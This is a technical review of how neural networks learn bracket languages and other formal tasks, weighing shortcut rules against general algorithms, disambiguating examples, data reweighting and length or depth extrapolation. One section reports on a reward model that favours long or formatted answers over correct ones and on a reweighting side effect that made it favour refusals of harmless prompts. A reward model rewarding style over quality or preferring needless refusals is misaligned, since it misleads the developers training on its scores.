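The researchers varied the proportions of the two sentence types while keeping the total number of sentences fixed. When only 5% had centre embedding, most seeds scored below chance on test sentences with an interrupting phrase and around chance on those with an interrupting clause. When the proportion rose to 50%, most seeds succeeded on both. Every seed was perfect in-distribution at every proportion. Changing the proportions therefore changed which rule most of the networks learned, even though neither sentence type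 showed where the rules disagree.

Qin and colleagues explain the effect by what a network must track to predict words. When modifying clauses come only at the end of a sentence, nearby words are usually enough to identify which noun goes with which verb. A centre-embedded clause has its own subject and verb, and its length varies, so the network has to track two relationships at once. Representing the sentence's structure does this more efficiently than rules about nearby words, and the network can then use the same representation to choose the verb's form. These networks learned to predict every word in turn, so sentence structure could affect the loss at many points. The bracket classifiers received only one label per string, which may partly explain why their data had a weaker effect.

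Linguistic theory had already suggested that centre embedding matters for learning grammar, so the researchers did not need susceptibilities to find the useful examples. They only needed to know what kind of computation the general rule requires.

But mixing the sentence types made the results less consistent across seeds. In the question task, when just 10% of the centre-embedded copying examples were replaced with simpler ones, some stable runs learned one rule and some learned the other. Some seeds never stabilised, whatever the mix.

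The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. Networks trained on few distinct structures memorised patterns specific to those structures and applied neither rule consistently. Networks trained on many tended to follow one general rule, and the share of centre-embedded sentences influenced which one. Copying a few helpful examples many times could therefore encourage memorisation. Wang and Murfet used four copies of each "almost equal" string and did not test whether 76,000 distinct strings would have worked better.

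### Reweighting data for a reward model

The main follow-up to patterning, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), applied it to a much larger network. This was a reward model, which scores possible responses to a prompt so that developers can use the scores to train a language model. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted responses even when those responses are worse. Style is then a proxy for quality, the intended basis for the score.

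They trained a model with nine billion parameters on 74,508 pairs of responses, each labeled with the better response. Their benchmark contains rewritten versions of correct and incorrect responses. In its "easy" comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in its "hard" comparisons, the incorrect one does. They measured how each training pair affected the expected losses on the benchmark, then calculated weights for the pairs that were intended to lower the hard loss and raise the easy loss. Unlike in the bracket experiment, they used these weights for retraining. These losses also do not change when the training data change, which avoids the difficulty with the local learning coefficient.

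Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on the easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. In the chat category, easy and hard accuracy both ended at about 66%, which suggests the model relied much less on style there. In the coding category, accuracy on the hard comparisons barely changed.

The follow-up included a simple comparison, which the bracket experiment lacked. In a single run, the researchers based the weights only on the difference in length between the two responses. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, so the model had become biased towards short responses. Accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning. These results favour patterning, although the researchers did not tune the strength of the length-based weights.

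Patterning had a serious side effect of its own. For prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. This was partly because the weights reduced the influence of 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal and the better one a much longer answer, and even reversed the labels of some of these pairs. Restoring the normal weights for these pairs recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and preserved the improvement on hard comparisons.

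The same weights also raised hard accuracy in smaller and larger models from the same family, by 16.0 and 13.6 points respectively, but by only 2.8 points in a model from a different family.

The result shows that patterning can work on a realistic problem, but the experiment differs from the bracket experiment in more than scale. In preference datasets of this kind, the longer response is the better one only about 56% to 63% of the time. The training data therefore already contained many pairs for which length was misleading, and reweighting could give them more influence. The researchers also set their target using benchmark comparisons in which style and quality favour different responses. The changes were again large, and Wang and colleagues say that the theory supplies only a direction for the weights. The evidence that such a large step in this direction still helps is experimental.

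### Hiding the information a shortcut needs

Another approach keeps the examples and answers the same but restricts what the network can read. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a language model to solve a problem in steps. In ordinary chain-of-thought training, the model reads everything written so far. In the recursive version, it solves each subproblem in a separate context and passes back only the answer.

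One of their examples is add(square(double(2)), 1), with arithmetic modulo 10. The steps give 4, then 6, then 7. A model that reads the whole record can use patterns in it that are unrelated to the current calculation. For instance, if an inner result equals the final answer in every training problem, the model can copy that result and get all of those problems right.

The chain-of-thought and recursive models trained on the same problems and answers. With enough data, the chain-of-thought model matched the recursive one in-distribution, but it failed on problems whose written solutions were only modestly longer than those in training. The recursive model stayed accurate on problems with much longer solutions. When an inner result matched the answer in every training problem, the chain-of-thought model learned to copy it. The recursive model could not use this shortcut because the inner result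 was outside the context it could read.

Yang and colleagues explain this using description length. The chain-of-thought model can represent the general procedure, but a learner biased toward the shortest rule will learn to copy instead if copying is shorter and fits the data. Isolating each context rules out copying, leaving only rules that use just the relevant information.

Hiding irrelevant information works only if the designer knows which information is irrelevant and the shortcut depends on it. Equal-Count and Nested both depend on every bracket in the string, so hiding any bracket would affect both rules.

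## How many disambiguating examples are enough?

With one disambiguating example, Equal-Count no longer fits the training data perfectly. But under the free-energy formula, a simple solution that makes a few mistakes can still be preferred to a more complex one that makes none. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes the simple solution can make before the complex one is preferred.

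### A break-even estimate

This estimate is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose that k of the n training examples are disambiguating, and that Equal-Count's loss on each of them is c higher than Nested's. The two rules do equally well on everything else, so their total losses differ by k·c. If Nested's local learning coefficient is higher by g, the log odds in favour of Nested are

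k·c − g·log n

Equal-Count therefore loses its advantage once

k > g·log n / c

With g = 10, n = 200,000 and c = 5 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), the threshold is 10 × 12.2 / 5, or about 24 examples, which is roughly one training string in 8,000.

Nobody has measured g or c for this purpose, so the figure of 24 is only an illustration. A gap of 2 would lower it to about 5 examples, and a gap of 50 would raise it to about 122. The size of the dataset matters much less, since a thousand times as many strings would raise the threshold only from 24 to 38. If the formula describes training well, the number of disambiguating examples matters far more than their share of the data.

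A loss of 5 nats means that the network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.7%, which is probably too high for Equal-Count. A network that follows Equal-Count must give all strings with equal counts the same probability of "reject". If 24 of these strings are labeled "reject" and 100,000 are labeled "accept", its total loss is lowest when that probability is about 0.00024. It then loses 8.3 nats on each disambiguating example, plus a small amount on every nested string that adds up to about one more nat per disambiguating example. This lowers the threshold to about 12. Wrong labels would raise it again. If one nested string in a thousand were mislabeled "reject", Equal-Count would already give "reject" a probability of about 0.001, and it would take about 18 disambiguating examples to outweigh its advantage.

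The formula also predicts a sudden switch. With a gap of 10 and a cost of 5, the log odds are −22 at 20 examples and +23 at 29. Real networks would probably switch more gradually, because they often learn different rules from the same data when the seed changes.

### Memorised exceptions and weak gradients

A network could keep Equal-Count and memorise the disambiguating strings as exceptions. Each exception constrains the weights a little more and so raises the solution's coefficient. If each raises it by 0.2, the added penalty is 0.2 × 12.2 ≈ 2.4 nats, about half the penalty for getting the string wrong. Equal-Count with exceptions would then keep its advantage until there were about 50 exceptions. This argument is theoretical, but it gives a reason to use distinct strings, because 24 copies of `())(` require only one exception.

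Rare examples also have little influence during training. At 5 nats each, 24 mistakes add only 0.0006 nats to the average loss over 200,000 strings. In five passes through the data, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, a network would see disambiguating strings 120 times in a million examples. The formula assumes the learner has time to find both solutions, so it doesn't describe how long a network that already follows Equal-Count takes to develop a depth check when only one example in 8,000 requires it.

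*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes a task with a similarly rare case. Its transformers learned to complete artificial sentences generated by trees, in which each branching was equally likely to be two-way or three-way. Trees with only three-way branchings occurred with probability 2⁻¹³, also about one in 8,000, and the transformers learned to handle them last. Rarity was only part of the reason. The grammar also had many more three-way rules than two-way rules, which made each three-way rule harder to learn.

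### Patched shortcuts

A network that gets some disambiguating examples wrong can fix most of these errors by adding a simple check to Equal-Count, without learning Nested. For example, it could accept a string if the counts are equal, the first bracket is an opening one and the last is a closing one. At length 20, 48,620 strings pass this test, because nine of the 18 brackets in the middle must be opening ones. Of these, 16,796 are nested, so the patched rule wrongly accepts the other 31,824, which is 19% of the 167,960 strings on which Nested and Equal-Count differ.

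If a designer adds 20 of those 167,960 strings at random, the patched rule has a 1.5% chance of getting all 20 right. If it does, the training data will contradict Equal-Count but still fit a shortcut.

The table extends this calculation, which is also original to this report, to a series of patches. The last rule includes a depth check that misses strings whose depth is negative at only one position. A transformer could plausibly learn such a check, since a single violation can produce a very weak signal.

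| Shortcut | Errors at length 20 | Share of the 167,960 strings | Random strings needed for a 99% chance of at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-Count | 167,960 | 100% | 1 |
| Equal-Count with First-Symbol | 75,582 | 45% | 8 |
| Equal-Count with first and last symbols | 31,824 | 19% | 22 |
| The same, with a depth check that overlooks single violations | 7,072 | 4% | 108 |

One error is rarely enough to cancel a shortcut's advantage, however, and the number needed depends on the shortcut. If a shortcut gets a share r of the disambiguating strings wrong, a random sample must be 1/r times as large to produce the same total penalty as for a shortcut that gets them all wrong. Suppose the rule that checks the first and last symbols has a coefficient 8 below Nested's. About 20 errors would cancel its advantage, but it would take about 103 random disambiguating strings to produce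 them. A patch that lowers r can therefore increase the number of strings needed, even though it brings the shortcut closer to Nested in complexity.

The examples have to rule out the next shortcut as well as the current one, so it helps to choose strings that the better shortcuts get wrong. In the table, the earlier rules get wrong every string that a later rule gets wrong, and all four rules wrongly accept `())(()`. But if every disambiguating string in a training set had a single violation, a network could learn to look for exactly one violation, so the set should also include strings that go wrong in other ways. Researchers can also find useful strings by extracting an automaton from the trained network and searching for counterexamples.

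Patches of this kind do occur, even without disambiguating examples in training. The 18 First-Symbol networks of Li and colleagues behaved as if they had combined the first-symbol check with Equal-Count. Training on examples that plain Equal-Count gets wrong might produce such combinations more often.

### Non-members close to the language

A designer who can't list the likely shortcuts can still generate non-members that closely resemble members. Butoi and colleagues use randomly edited strings for this purpose, with each additional edit half as likely as the one before.

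For Dyck-1, at least half of these strings would have only one edit and so could not separate Nested from Equal-Count. The uniformly random candidates would supply more of the disambiguating strings, roughly 200 in a training set like theirs, with 10,000 examples of up to 40 symbols. That is about eight times the break-even estimate, although Dyck-1 is not one of the 18 languages they trained networks on.

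One of those languages was Dyck-(2,3), which has two bracket types and at most three levels of nesting. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols were tested on strings of up to 500. Mean accuracy was 70% for transformers, 91% for LSTMs and 95% for simple recurrent networks. When the best transformer was tested on 50 new strings outside the language, its loss was highest on those one or two edits away from a valid string, even though its training set contained many such strings.

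Those 50 strings could be far longer than any in training, so the errors don't show that the transformer would have failed on short ones. A second language, Cycle Navigation, gives more direct evidence that even larger numbers of disambiguating examples can fail. Each string lists moves around a ring of five positions and ends with a digit for the final position. All three architectures stalled at 93% accuracy because they accepted strings with the right format and the wrong digit. Editing a single move often produces such a string, so the training data probably contained many of them. More adversarial examples, more training data and larger networks did not solve the problem.

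Butoi and colleagues also tried giving the networks more information about each member by adding next-symbol prediction, language modelling or both to the training objective. Next-symbol prediction was crucial for simple recurrent networks on one language, but language modelling lowered the LSTM's accuracy on parity. Neither addition helped consistently, and the plain accept-or-reject objective was the best choice more often than any other. Next-symbol targets for Dyck-1 logically rule out Equal-Count, but these results are a reason to test whether training on those targets stops networks from learning Equal-Count.

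In another set of runs, the researchers used validation strings of up to 80 symbols, instead of 40, to adjust the learning rate and decide when to stop training. The reported scores were higher, and the best simple recurrent network reached 100% on Dyck-(2,3). But these scores are the best of 40 runs, while the scores with shorter validation strings are averages of 10, so the comparison doesn't show how much the longer strings helped.

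### Rare sequences in the flip-flop task

An older large-scale experiment compared rare training examples with other remedies. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained networks to remember one bit. Each string is a list of instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a bit. After "read", the network must output the bit that followed the most recent "write".

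In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and the rest were split evenly between "write" and "read". One test set was sparse, with 98% "ignore" instructions, so the network often had to look back a long way. The other was dense, with only 10%. Every test string was possible under the training distribution, but many were extremely unlikely.

The main transformer had six layers and 19 million weights. It made no errors on new strings from the training distribution but occasional errors on both test sets. The error rate varied between seeds and even within a single run. A small LSTM trained on one-twentieth as many strings made no errors in any of 100 runs.

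The training settings imply that the transformer had seen some of the hard cases. For a read late in a string, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions was a "write" is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Across 160,000 training strings, this would happen for about 70 of the 4.2 million reads. In the sparse test set, the same chance is 37%. Seventy examples would exceed the break-even estimate for brackets, yet they didn't prevent errors. The comparison is loose, because nobody has identified the rule the transformer followed instead or measured its coefficient.

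Liu and colleagues then tried many ways of reducing the errors, training 10,625 transformers in all. They varied weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and tried penalties that push attention to concentrate on fewer positions. Some of these changes cut the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably eliminated errors on both test sets. Attention could still focus sharply on the wrong "write". Training on more data from the original distribution improved results on sparse strings but worsened them on dense ones.

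Adding rare strings to the training data worked far better. Training on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings sharply reduced errors on all three types, and the researchers detected no errors in 6 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence for changing the data before adjusting the regularisation. We can infer little from it about the effect of adding only a few disambiguating examples, because two-thirds of the mixture came from the two kinds of string that had been rare. Even with that much exposure, 19 of the 25 runs made at least one mistake, so nearly perfect accuracy is much easier to achieve than a general algorithm.

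### Inoculation

Much smaller amounts of disambiguating data were enough in some experiments on English. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words in ordinary text, and trained it to classify sentences using data that fit two rules. One rule used a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the".

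To *inoculate* a network against the surface rule, they replaced a small part of the training set with sentences that contradict it. The doses were 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of 10,000 sentences, which is 10, 30 or 100 examples. They compared networks that had first learned from different amounts of text:

| Words of earlier training | Dose at which the linguistic rule began to prevail |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | the shift was still incomplete at 1% |
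| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already under way with no inoculation |

These are overall patterns across 20 pairs of features, and individual pairs varied a lot. In one pair, the surface feature was whether the sentence used title case, and the linguistic feature was whether it had an irregular past-tense verb. The network pretrained on 30 billion words needed only 10 disambiguating examples for this pair, while those pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. When the surface feature was sentence length, most networks did not rely on it even without disambiguating examples.

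Warstadt and colleagues checked whether the networks could detect each feature when the training data were unambiguous. Most could, including many that tended to use the surface rule when both rules fit. So the extra text mainly changed which feature a network tended to use, and therefore how many disambiguating examples it needed.

The break-even formula can describe this pattern. With 10,000 training examples and an extra loss of 5 nats on each disambiguating example, doses of 10, 30 and 100 would offset coefficient gaps of about 5, 16 and 54. On this reading, earlier training narrows the gap. But the formula doesn't include where training starts, which is what the researchers changed, so it can't explain why earlier training has this effect. These doses also can't be applied directly to brackets, where the networks start from random weights and may have no depth check to switch to.

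### Varying the number directly

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varies the number of disambiguating examples in a bracket dataset. Wang and Murfet tested only one amount of each kind of string, and none of those strings was disambiguating.

The closest recent work is *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* by Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), who generated strings from probabilistic automata. These automata move at random between a finite number of states and produce a symbol at each step. The sampling method fixes how many times a chosen event occurs across the whole training set, but otherwise follows the automaton's probabilities.

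One of their automata produced either strings of a's or strings with an odd number of b's, which require the network to track parity. The researchers varied how often the parity states occurred in sets of 500 strings and measured how far each network's predictions at those states were from the true probabilities. As those states occurred more often, the transformer's error levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of that. More examples of a computation may therefore stop helping if the architecture has trouble learning it. The experiment did not include a shortcut that fit the same data, so it can't show how many examples a network needs to overcome one.

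It does show why the number of examples has to be controlled carefully. Making the automaton produce parity strings more often provides more examples, but it also changes string lengths. In a larger experiment with random 50-state automata, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared datasets in which a symbol happened to be rare or common. Up to about 250 occurrences, the networks appeared to do worse as the symbol became more common. When the researchers set the number of occurrences themselves, the networks did better with more of them. The results differed because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn.

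A bracket experiment could avoid this problem by replacing some of Li and colleagues' "reject" strings with disambiguating strings of the same lengths. It would need many seeds for each number of disambiguating strings, and separate scores for the strings that each patched shortcut gets wrong. Repeating it with a dataset ten times as large would help to show whether the break-even formula or weak gradients better explain the threshold. The formula predicts that the threshold in the example above would rise only from 24 to 29 disambiguating strings. If weak gradients are the main obstacle, and the network makes a tenth as many passes through the larger dataset, it would need about the same share of disambiguating strings as before, or roughly 240.

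## Do longer or deeper training strings produce a general algorithm?

A string like `())(` can rule out Equal-Count, but not a network that follows Nested only up to some length or depth. Training on longer or more deeply nested strings can rule out networks with lower limits, but not those whose limits lie beyond the training data. Even so, a wider range of strings could lead gradient training to a procedure with no limit.

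Experiments on this question use two kinds of test. *Interpolation* tests use strings whose lengths or depths fall between values in the training set. *Extrapolation* tests use strings whose lengths or depths fall outside the training range, usually above it. A network can do well on interpolation tests and fail on extrapolation tests.

### Which lengths to include

Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, asked whether the mix of lengths matters when the range stays the same. They trained small LSTMs to predict the permitted next symbols in aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, with n between 1 and 50. They chose n in four ways, which differ greatly in how often the ends of the range occur:

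| How they chose n | Chance that n = 1 | Chance that n = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 2% | 2% |
| U-shaped | 18% | 18% |
| Mostly short | 9% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Mostly long | 1 in 3.2 million | 9% |

They trained ten networks for each combination of language and distribution. After every 1,000 training strings, they tested each network on all the language's strings in order of length and noted the first and fifth errors. Uniform lengths gave the best results on all three languages, and the U-shaped mix came second on the two longer ones.

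The networks trained on mostly short strings learned the languages up to about n = 50 on average, although fewer than one in 1,000 of their training strings had n above 40. In the two longer languages, the networks trained on mostly long strings made errors on short strings but got many longer ones right. The shortest strings are a special case. For example, *ab* is the only string in aⁿbⁿ that ends right after the first b, so training that almost never includes it does little to teach the network this case.

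The researchers also varied the range of n, using 1 to 30, 1 to 50 and 50 to 100. Wider ranges let the networks handle longer strings. Networks trained only on n from 50 to 100 also learned most of the shorter strings of aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but they always failed on the shortest string of aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

None of this produced exact counting. One network with 36 hidden units, tested on 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, predicted the end of the string three symbols too early, an error of 0.3%. Its internal values still rose and fell like a counter's. Extra hidden units made training more stable but did not necessarily let the networks handle longer strings.

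### How a small counting error grows

In 2019, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues trained LSTMs on Dyck-1 that were almost perfect at twice the training length. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) repeated the experiment and added tests on much longer strings. Ten single-cell LSTMs were trained on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Every network scored at least 99.8% on strings of 52 to 100 symbols, but no network got any of 100 strings of 1,000 symbols right. On these longer strings, the first error came at position 917 on average.

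One possible cause is the small mismatch in size between steps up and steps down that Weiss and colleagues described. Another is that the gate that preserves the old count stays slightly below 1, so the count gradually shrinks. El-Naggar and colleagues found that few of their networks had any gate that reached the end of its range.

A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why training on short strings tolerates a leak. Suppose a cell adds and subtracts exactly 1 but keeps only a fraction 1 − ε of its old value at each step. When ε is small, the error in the count is approximately

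ε × (the sum of the depths at all earlier positions)

For 25 opening brackets followed by 25 closing brackets, that sum is 25² = 625. With ε = 0.001, the cell's value is 0.39 when one bracket is still open and −0.61 when none is. In other strings of up to 50 symbols, the value is between 0.39 and 1 at depth 1 and never above zero at depth 0. A threshold of 0.2 therefore separates the two cases on every possible training string.

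On a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, the same cell reaches zero after about 332 closing brackets, when 168 are still open. To handle this string, ε would have to be below about 1/250,000, compared with 1/625 for the training strings, so a string 20 times as long requires an ε 400 times smaller. The limit on unequal steps tightens more slowly, because their error grows only in proportion to the number of brackets.

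The networks' errors fit this account. El-Naggar and colleagues tested the networks on alternating blocks of 500 opening and 500 closing brackets. Most LSTMs failed shortly before position 1,000, as they would if the count reached zero too soon. For instance, a leak of 0.0001 would bring the count to zero after about 476 closing brackets. The LSTMs also did better on shorter blocks, which a leak explains but unequal steps alone do not.

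Longer training should reduce the leak, but only slowly. The gate is a sigmoid, and when its value is 1 − ε, its slope is approximately ε, so the gradient that would close the gap shrinks along with the gap. El-Naggar and colleagues trained some networks for 100 passes through the data instead of 30 and saw no additional benefit.

They also checked whether validation loss predicted these failures. Across 60 saved LSTMs, it explained about half of the variation in where the first error occurred. That sample included networks saved after one pass through the data, which makes a correlation easier to find. In the 2018 experiments, ten fully trained networks reached similar losses on aⁿbⁿcⁿ but made their first errors at different lengths.

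### Longer strings with limited depth

The calculation also suggests that length is less of a problem when depth is limited. If depth never exceeds 10, the sum of the depths in a string of 1,000 symbols is below 10,000, compared with 250,000 for the most deeply nested string. A cell could then tolerate a leak about 25 times as large.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, found a similar pattern for languages with several bracket types, where a network needs to keep a stack. They trained networks to predict the permitted next symbols in 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. One version of the data had unlimited depth, and another had a maximum depth of 10 in both the training and test strings. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

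| Language | Network | Unlimited depth, 52–100 symbols | Depth up to 10, 52–100 symbols | Depth up to 10, 102–150 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 75.1% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 21.8% | 92.1% | 36.3% |
| Dyck-4 | LSTM | 50.7% | 95.1% | 87.0% |
| Dyck-4 | Transformer | 36.6% | 49.3% | 5.6% |

These figures are averages over the five best settings for each network, so a typical setting would have done worse. They show that LSTMs can handle strings three times as long as those in training if the strings are no deeper. When depth is limited, even short strings can take the network through all the important memory states. The figures don't show that removing deep strings from training helps, because the test excluded them too.

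Bhattamishra and colleagues then varied depth. They kept string lengths between 2 and 100 symbols, trained on depths up to 15 and tested on five sets of increasingly deep strings. Accuracy fell gradually for both architectures, but transformers did better than LSTMs. In these experiments, greater depth was the main obstacle for LSTMs and greater length for transformers. The researchers suggest that the transformers failed on long strings because these contained position codes absent from training.

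Instead of changing the data, researchers can change the network or add a penalty on how it distributes its attention. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* describes a recurrent network that updates its memory five times per symbol with the same weights. After training on strings of at most 40 symbols with depth at most 5, it predicted about 80% of symbols correctly in strings of 100,000, where guessing gives about 50%. Ordinary LSTMs and transformers deteriorated soon after the training length, so this is a large improvement, but a network that gets one symbol in five wrong isn't following the stack rule exactly.

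### Depths between and beyond those in training

*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of interpolation and extrapolation in nesting depth. The transformers had four layers and about a million weights. Their main task was to find the most deeply nested pair in a valid string and write out the opening brackets on the path to it. For `([]{()})`, the answer is `({(`. The network therefore had to use the nesting but did not have to reject invalid strings.

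The networks were first trained on strings of 32 pairs, all with a depth of 16. They were right on 99.8% of new strings of that kind, 34.9% of strings with the same depth but other lengths, and 0.0% of strings with the same length but other depths. The same thing happened with strings of 64 and 128 pairs.

A simple shortcut could produce the zero accuracy. When every training string has depth 16, every correct answer has exactly 16 brackets, and a constant feature like this is particularly easy for a network to rely on. A network that always writes 16 brackets is wrong at every other depth. Valle and Reid did not report whether the wrong answers had 16 brackets, but this would be easy to check.

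They then used strings of 32 pairs at 24 depths, training on many of the depths and withholding the others. The table gives the average accuracy on withheld depths over ten seeds, with the standard deviation. In the last column, the training examples included worked steps as well as the answer.

| Withheld depths | Answers only | With worked steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 93.6% ± 4.5 | 95.4% ± 2.1 |
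| Even numbers | 98.5% ± 2.5 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Two blocks | 94.6% ± 2.4 | 98.7% ± 0.4 |
| Middle of the range | 80.5% ± 9.7 | 98.0% ± 2.0 |
| Greatest | 50.9% ± 5.4 | 66.7% ± 9.4 |
| Smallest | 39.6% ± 2.0 | 21.6% ± 7.4 |

The first four rows test interpolation and the last two test extrapolation. With training on varied depths, networks no longer failed completely, and small gaps barely reduced their accuracy. But networks trained on shallower strings got only half of the deepest strings right. They also did badly on strings shallower than any in training, which a procedure that works at any depth would handle.

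Even these results relied partly on strings from outside the training range. Valle and Reid chose the learning rate, the weight decay and when in training to save each network by testing on some of the withheld depths, though not on those used for the final scores. A designer without deeper strings could not do this.

Seeing deep strings in another task did not help either. One network learned two tasks that each withheld different strings, so it saw every kind of string in training for at least one task. It still failed on many strings it had seen only in the other task. The network therefore had trouble applying the procedure at those depths, not reading unfamiliar input.

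### Worked steps

In the worked steps, the network repeatedly removes the shallowest remaining innermost pair and writes out the shortened string, until only the path to the deepest pair is left. In testing, it has to produce these steps itself.

Including the steps in training helped most with the gap in the middle of the range. Replacing them with dots in training reduced accuracy on randomly withheld depths from 95.4% to 9.8%, so the improvement came from the steps themselves and not just from having extra symbols to compute with.

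The worked steps made performance worse when the shallowest strings were withheld. A string of 32 pairs with depth d needs about 32 − d removals, so shallow strings require the most steps. Withholding them also withheld the longest solutions, so the network had to extrapolate in the number of steps as well as in depth. Worked steps can replace one extrapolation problem with another, and a designer needs to check which quantity grows outside the training range.

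### One transformer in 135

Altabaa and colleagues tested extrapolation on Dyck-1, using next-symbol targets that rule out Equal-Count. They trained each network on strings of 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32 bracket pairs and tested it on strings of up to 256 pairs (512 brackets). They trained five seeds for each of the 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding, or 135 networks in all. A network counted as successful only if it got at least 90% of strings entirely right at every string length tested.

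With unlimited nesting depth, one network succeeded. It had four layers and no positional encoding, apart from a special symbol marking the start of the string. The other four seeds with the same settings failed. Gradient training can therefore find a solution that works at eight times the training length, but a single run with these settings would probably fail. Some theorems give sufficient training lengths for certain idealised learners, but they don't cover ordinary gradient training.

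No network succeeded when depth was limited to 4. One possible reason is that a transformer that averages over the string calculates depth divided by position. With unlimited depth, it only has to detect whether this number is above zero. With a limit of 4, it also has to detect when depth is exactly 4, and the average at that depth shrinks as the string gets longer. But Bhattamishra and colleagues found that limiting depth made longer strings much easier for LSTMs. Whether a depth limit helps apparently depends on how the network represents depth.

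Training on strings of 256 pairs from the start failed in a separate experiment by Altabaa and colleagues, which used a four-layer network with a common positional encoding. When they trained and tested at a single size with unlimited nesting depth, at least one network succeeded at each size up to 64 pairs, but none did at 128 or 256, even with 65,536 training strings.

The failed networks got 20% to 33% of the long strings right, close to what a shortcut based on position would achieve. Each training set contained strings of only one length. In about a quarter of long Dyck-1 strings, depth returns to zero only at the end, so a network can get these right by allowing both brackets everywhere in the middle and predicting the end at the last position. Longer strings make this shortcut less accurate than exact counting, but they also make exact counting harder to learn. The only success in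 the extrapolation experiment used no positional encoding, so these failures may partly reflect the choice of encoding.

### Trading length for depth

Adding deeper strings can also make performance on long strings worse. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, Wei (2026) trained networks to accept or reject arithmetic expressions made of the placeholder `id`, plus signs, multiplication signs and brackets. The training expressions had at most 12 symbols, and few of the valid ones had brackets nested two or more deep. Wei compared a transformer of about 166,000 weights with a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update based on their neighbours, using one learned rule.

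After ordinary training, both networks classified unnested expressions of 1,000 symbols perfectly, but neither could handle nesting deeper than one level. The transformer scored 0% on `((id))`, which has five symbols. Wei then changed the training data so that about 30% of it consisted of expressions with depths of 2 to 4. After this change, the transformer handled simple nesting up to depth 7, but its accuracy at 1,000 symbols fell from 100% to 75%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The cellular automaton reached depth 10 on the same kind of nesting and also got worse at long expressions.

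Because two such different networks showed the same trade-off, Wei attributes it to their training more than to either architecture. The original success at 1,000 symbols may also be less impressive than it looks. In an expression without brackets, a network only has to check that placeholders and operators alternate, which it can do by comparing neighbouring symbols. This check works at any length but doesn't involve nesting. It is not enough for deep training strings, and the network may replace it with a method that gets worse with length, such as inexact counting. If so, the networks that succeeded at 1,000 symbols had not learned a general algorithm either.

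Wei kept the limit of 12 symbols in each condition, so the experiment doesn't rule out one network learning both. The obvious next test is to train on some long expressions, some deep ones and some that are both. The 2018 results on mixed lengths suggest keeping plenty of short, shallow ones as well.

### Does the typical run improve, or only the best one?

A wider training range can raise the average score without making success more reliable. El-Naggar and colleagues (2023) trained the single linear cell whose exact weights they had worked out on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets, with ten runs at each length. One task was to classify whether a string had more opening than closing brackets, and the other was to classify the difference as positive, zero or negative. The table shows accuracy on strings of 50 brackets for cells without a bias term.

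| Task | Training length | Average | Worst run | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two answers | 2 | 69.0% | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| Two answers | 4 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Two answers | 8 | 92.7% | 78.7% | 98.0% |
| Three answers | 2 | 51.4% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Three answers | 4 | 67.2% | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Three answers | 8 | 85.7% | 66.7% | 100% |

Lengthening the training strings from 2 to 4 brackets improved every figure. Lengthening them from 4 to 8 raised the averages and the best runs, but the worst run got worse on the first task and stayed the same on the second. The weights moved closer to the exact values as the training strings got longer but generally did not reach them. A perfect score at 50 brackets doesn't require exact weights, for the same reason that a leaky LSTM can be perfect on its training strings.

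A type of network can also do worse on average and still produce the best single run. In the 2022 experiments, El-Naggar and colleagues trained 30 single-cell ReLU networks and kept the best ten. These averaged 74% on strings of 52 to 100 symbols, far below the LSTMs. But the only network of any type that got any of the 1,000-symbol strings right was a ReLU network, which got 4% of them. A ReLU counter has no gates that must reach the end of their range, so a run can occasionally get very close to the exact weights, though most don't.

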